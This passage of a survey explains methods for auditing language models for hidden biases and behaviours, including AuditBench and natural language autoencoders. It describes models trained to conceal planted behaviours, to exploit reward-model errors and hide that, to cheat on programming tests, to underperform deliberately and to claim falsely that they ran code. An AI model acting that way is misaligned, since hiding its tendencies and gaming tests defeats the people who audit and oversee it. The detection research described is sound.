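- In Tam's earlier work, pushing the post-trained model along the whole probe direction did reverse its political stance. The connection can't be completely cut, although it may take a stronger push to activate it.

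The study also shows that a direction's name can be misleading. The post-trained model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. About two thirds of that score came from a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Most of the contribution from active features came from one that responded to numbered lists and formal language. Republicans had used that format more often in the tweets, so a neutral list scored as slightly Republican.

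### What a successful push proves

If steering along a direction changes a decision, the later layers can respond to that direction, but they may not do so in normal use. Removing a direction is better evidence when the outputs are already biased, as in the hiring study, because the auditor can see whether the existing gap closes. Random directions would be a useful control here, as they would for ROBIN.

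When the outputs look fair, the auditor can keep the push within the range that real inputs produce. For a matched pair with vectors $h_A$ and $h_B$, one way is to give A the value that B has along the direction and leave the rest of A unchanged:

$$h'_A = h_A + \big((h_B - h_A) \cdot u\big)\,u$$

If applications A and B score 3 and 5 along the race direction, this test moves A's score to 5 and no further. It could reveal an effect that swapping the names misses. Suppose a name lowers the chance of approval by 3 percentage points through the race direction and raises it by 3 through another route. Swapping the names would show no gap, but changing only the race direction would. If a later update weakened the other route, a gap could appear in the model's decisions. Neither the mortgage study nor the credit audit ran this test on its matched pairs.

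### Does a bias that never reaches the outputs matter?

Hidden bias is worrying mainly because it may surface under conditions the audit didn't cover, as in the hiring study, where gaps appeared once the prompts described a company. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore recommend testing both outputs and internals. They suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic directions doesn't systematically change decisions.

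Some systems also use a model's internal vectors without generating any text. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that models that process images and text internally associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, yet some or most of the models answered "male" when they had to choose a gender for an ambiguous image. In a system that sorts or matches people by these vectors, the internal association would matter even if the model never expressed it in words.

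However, a model needs to represent race and gender for many legitimate purposes, such as translating pronouns or recognising a discriminatory job advert. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) warns that suppressing sensitive concepts can make a model worse at detecting bias. Cyberey and colleagues accept that biased representations don't necessarily lead to unfair outcomes, and Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether removing demographic information is desirable. A rule that no push may change a decision would also work only if it limited the size of the push, since a large enough push can disrupt any model.

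A lender deciding whether to use a model should first consider its effect on applicants, which output tests with realistic applications measure most directly. An internal finding such as the one in Gemma isn't enough to reject the model, but it helps the lender choose what to test next. The lender could try names with stronger racial associations, longer application files and the exact instructions its staff will use, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the instructions change. The lender has more reason for caution if the vendor plans to fine-tune the model on past lending decisions, because the model already distinguishes the two groups and could learn from those decisions to treat them differently.

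## Searching for biases nobody has specified in advance

Almost every method described so far starts with a suspected bias. An auditor who suspects a bias about nurses can build matched pairs or compute a gender direction, but neither method will reveal that a model favours one soft drink or one country's foreign policy if nobody thinks to check for it.

Researchers test whether internal tools help with such an open search by planting a known tendency in a model, giving a set of tools to an investigator who doesn't know what the tendency is, and counting how often the investigator finds it. The first investigators were teams of people, who can take the test only once because they know the answer afterwards. Newer tests use a language model instead, since it can start again without knowing the answer as often as needed.

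### How AuditBench works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some resemble biases, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, scepticism about laws that regulate AI, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Others, such as cheating on programming tests, are not biases in the usual sense.

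Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. Half of them learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. All of them were then trained further not to reveal it. The milder kind of this training used only examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour, while the stricter kind also penalised answers that do.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and usually gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. In a real audit, someone would have to follow up all ten without knowing which was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each model and tool.

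| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same with varied prompts from a second model: text completion | 58.0% |
| The same: user sampling | 53.2% |
| The same: prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

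Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. None of these methods worked better than plain chat until a second copy of Haiku wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator received all the results.

The bias towards Anthropic's researchers shows why this can work. Chatting with the model rarely revealed it, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked there, because its training material had led it to expect them. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

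### Where white-box tools helped

The benchmark's five white-box tools are two forms of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, which gives an early version of its next-word prediction. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors.

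These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same milder training, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stricter training. Averaged over all 56 models, the five tools did about as well as chat alone, largely because honesty steering lowered the success rate by 13 points. The other four must therefore have raised it by about 3 points on average.

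Internal tools helped a lot in some cases. In one model, chat alone revealed the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for a sparse autoencoder and 14 for an activation oracle. But text completion and prefilling with varied prompts, which don't require access to the model's internals, each revealed it in 15.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the internal tools. The investigator could pursue a suspicion by giving the prompt-writing tools a hint and running them again, but the autoencoder, logit lens and oracle always returned results for the same 50 general questions. A bias that appears only in discussions of Russia may leave little trace in the vectors for a question about the model's goals.

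Which tool worked best also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, but in an average of about 31% on those that had learned from conversations. On the conversation-trained models that had undergone the stricter training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

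### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

A tool's output can contain strong evidence that the investigator never uses. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One cause is that the investigator may not run the tool at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it.

Tools can also distract the investigator. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

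Even relevant evidence can be hard to interpret. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features are an obvious clue to someone who already knows about the cheating, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Developers of auditing tools often judge an output by whether it relates to a behaviour they already know about, which is much easier than inferring an unknown behaviour from the output. A person auditing a hiring model would face the same difficulty with a long list of active features.

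### Putting internal vectors into words

Features need someone to interpret them, so Anthropic researchers have tried to produce readable descriptions directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first receives one internal vector $h$ and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens about it. The second receives only the text and rebuilds the vector as $\hat h$. The score is the share of variation that the rebuilt vectors capture:

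$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the rebuilt vectors have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score does not reward text for being true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. Training both copies on ordinary summaries of passages first prevented this, but the explanations still contain false statements. For example, one explanation of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than details, and statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check this only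 for claims about the input text, because there is no independent record of what a vector represents.

The method helped researchers investigate an unplanned bias during the development of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". It seemed to be inferring the user's native language from weak cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. The explanations helped them find the cause, but the odd answers had already revealed the problem.

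Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with planted biases. Its training had included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during post-training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these errors, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. To succeed, the investigator had to discover that the model represented these habits as reward-model errors.

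Investigators with the new tool could do this without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't help. The tool did not significantly increase the number of individual habits they found. Results depended on the layer, since the output of a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. When investigators could search the pretraining text alone, they often found the invented study almost at once, and the new tool added nothing.

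### Adapters that make a model describe its behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, change the model so that it reports its own tendencies. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. They hope the adapter also works on copies whose behaviour nobody knows.

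On AuditBench, investigators with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the lead may be smaller. Sheshadri and colleagues have since found that about 11% of the pairs used in the stricter training against disclosure mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They retrained the affected models, repeated all the experiments and now report 58.0% for text completion. The adapter's 59% apparently comes from the earlier models.

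In a Llama version of the model with the reward-model habits, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 habits in 100 questions, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. The adapter never revealed the reason behind the habits, a reason that natural language autoencoders had helped to find.

False alarms are the main weakness. On two models that deliberately underperform on tests, the adapter reported this kind of behaviour in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% on models that don't do it. Suppose one model in ten underperforms deliberately. A single report would then raise the probability from 10% to only about 19%:

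$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.330}{0.1 \times 0.330 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19$$

The adapter also works less well on tendencies that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter, 22% and 26% of answers described them correctly. When the base model had the behaviours from the start, the figures were 8% and 10%. Pretraining biases fall into the second case, because every fine-tuned copy shares them.

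### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

A model that already has a tendency should need less training to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this as a test. They fine-tune a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights change, typically 3 to 25%. They then compare the result with unrestricted fine-tuning:

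$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score with a fraction } p \text{ of the weights}}{\text{behaviour score with all the weights}}$$

If the scores are 32 and 50, $R$ is 0.64. A high value counts as evidence only when other models, or other behaviours in the same model, score much lower. Models won't differ much if so many weights can change that every model learns the behaviour, or so few that none does.

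Kane and colleagues applied this method to AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3 14B. They first checked that the planted behaviour was present. It had to appear in more than half of the answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and its rate had to be clearly more than 20 percentage points higher than in ordinary Qwen. Only 7 of 13 models passed, and the method distinguished all 7 from ordinary Qwen.

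The six that failed include the preference for Russia, self-promotion and flattery. The perfect record therefore covers only behaviours that show up strongly under the right prompt, not the subtle ones that most resemble absorbed biases. Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests did find the planted behaviours in the Qwen models, so the two teams must have measured them differently. When an investigator finds nothing in one of the six, there may have been little to find.

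The method requires examples of a suspected behaviour, so it can't be used without a hypothesis. But researchers don't need to know what triggers the behaviour, and the examples don't have to match it exactly. To detect scepticism about AI laws, for instance, the researchers used answers that dismissed AI companies' internal safety checks. In Qwen3.6 35B, which nobody had tampered with, training 5% of the adapter weights gave an $R$ of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, a behaviour that other researchers had found with a large search over prompts. $R$ was 0 for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, which the same search had not found. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

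### Exaggerating the difference from a base model

An auditor who also has the model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned can start the search from the difference between the two. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a preference for Fanta in one copy of Llama 3.2 3B and for owls in another. Each model showed its preference when asked about drinks or animals, respectively, but otherwise behaved normally.

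To expose the suspect model's hidden preference for Fanta, Talaei and colleagues attached a small trainable prefix to the original model and trained it to imitate the suspect model's next-token probabilities on 5,000 ordinary instructions. The prefix is too small to capture every difference between the two models. They argue that it captures the preference, which is the most consistent difference, and loses the scattered changes that had hidden it. Fanta then appears in the imitation's outputs in places where it wouldn't appear in the suspect model's.

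Petri, with instructions adapted to look for preferences, identified the Fanta bias in 33% of sessions with the suspect and 100% with the imitation. For owls, detection rose from 37% to 70%. Larger adapters and full retraining did worse, reaching 47% for Fanta. The method may have succeeded partly because the researchers planted the preference by having the model imitate a copy with a biased system prompt, and a trainable prefix acts on the model much as a prompt does. They report that the method also works in some other settings, including on a different family of models.

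### Tracing an unexplained behaviour to a feature

Sometimes an auditor has seen a model behave badly but doesn't know which tendency is responsible. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method from OpenAI for this case. They collect prompts to which the model sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes a good one. For each answer, they estimate how much less probable it would become if a sparse autoencoder feature returned to its average level:

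$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

$d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the internal vector at a token of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average vector over many texts, and $g$ is the slope of the loss. The loss is higher for less probable answers. If $g \cdot d_i$ is −0.2 and the vector lies 3 units above average along the feature, $\delta_i$ is 0.6. A feature scores highly only if it is active and makes the answer more probable. Subtracting the good answer's score from the bad answer's removes what the two have in common. The formula assumes a constant slope, so the researchers checked the top 100 features by steering.

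Researchers tried this method on a model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and on one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first for both models, though nobody had suspected a common cause. It was linked to words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and steering along it increased harmful answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. An auditor could apply the method to a hiring model that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects the same CV, to see whether the features behind the rejections suggest a bias to test.

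### Can planted behaviours stand in for absorbed ones?

The planted behaviours come from brief, narrow fine-tuning, whereas a model absorbs a bias such as the link between nurses and women from many sentences spread across trillions of tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find. Planting can also leave accidental traces. Before they fixed a bug in AuditBench, many of the affected models wrote imaginary user replies unrelated to the planted behaviour.

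The planted behaviours are in one respect harder to find than most absorbed biases, because the researchers trained the models not to reveal them. Models have not been trained to hide most absorbed biases, although post-training may suppress the most obvious signs.

A larger problem is that several methods look for differences between a model and its base. These methods are useful for finding what a supplier added during fine-tuning, but they can entirely miss biases from the pretraining text, because the two models usually share them. The adapter also had lower detection rates for behaviours already in the base model, which suggests the same limitation.

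Scoring is also harder without a planted answer, because a real model has many biases of different strengths and nobody has a complete list of them to check results against. The unplanned cases, such as the answers in Russian and the false claims about running code, are encouraging, but someone had already noticed the behaviour in both.

In a more realistic test, researchers would plant a bias in the pretraining text itself. They could add a skewed association to a public corpus, train one model with it and one without, and ask investigators to find the association. Small models like those of Trhlik and colleagues would make this affordable, but the tools would need adapting because these models can't hold a conversation.

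### Who can run these searches

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Varied prompts from a second model | Control over the prompt format, including prefilling or raw text |
| Natural language autoencoders | Weights and internal vectors, plus a lot of computing power |
| Introspection adapters | Weights of the base model and the suspect, plus many fine-tuned copies |
| Limited-parameter finetuning | Weights, plus examples of the suspected behaviour |
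| Distill to Detect | Weights of the base model, plus the suspect's full next-token probabilities |
| Latent attribution | Weights and internal vectors, plus a sparse autoencoder |

Even the black-box tools that did best on AuditBench need more access than an ordinary chat window provides. None of the methods strictly requires the model's training data, but the Anthropic researchers needed it to confirm why Claude was answering in Russian. Computing power is another barrier. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, not counting its initial training on summaries.

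Anyone with enough computing power can use all of these methods on models with public weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Outsiders depend on the developer for access to closed models. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, and Kane and colleagues suggest that these services could offer limited-parameter tests without releasing the weights.

The law does little to help outsiders get access to a model's internals. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Act doesn't give independent researchers, or companies that buy access to a model, a comparable right. A bank that wants to search a closed model for unknown biases therefore has to negotiate access or ask the developer to run the search.
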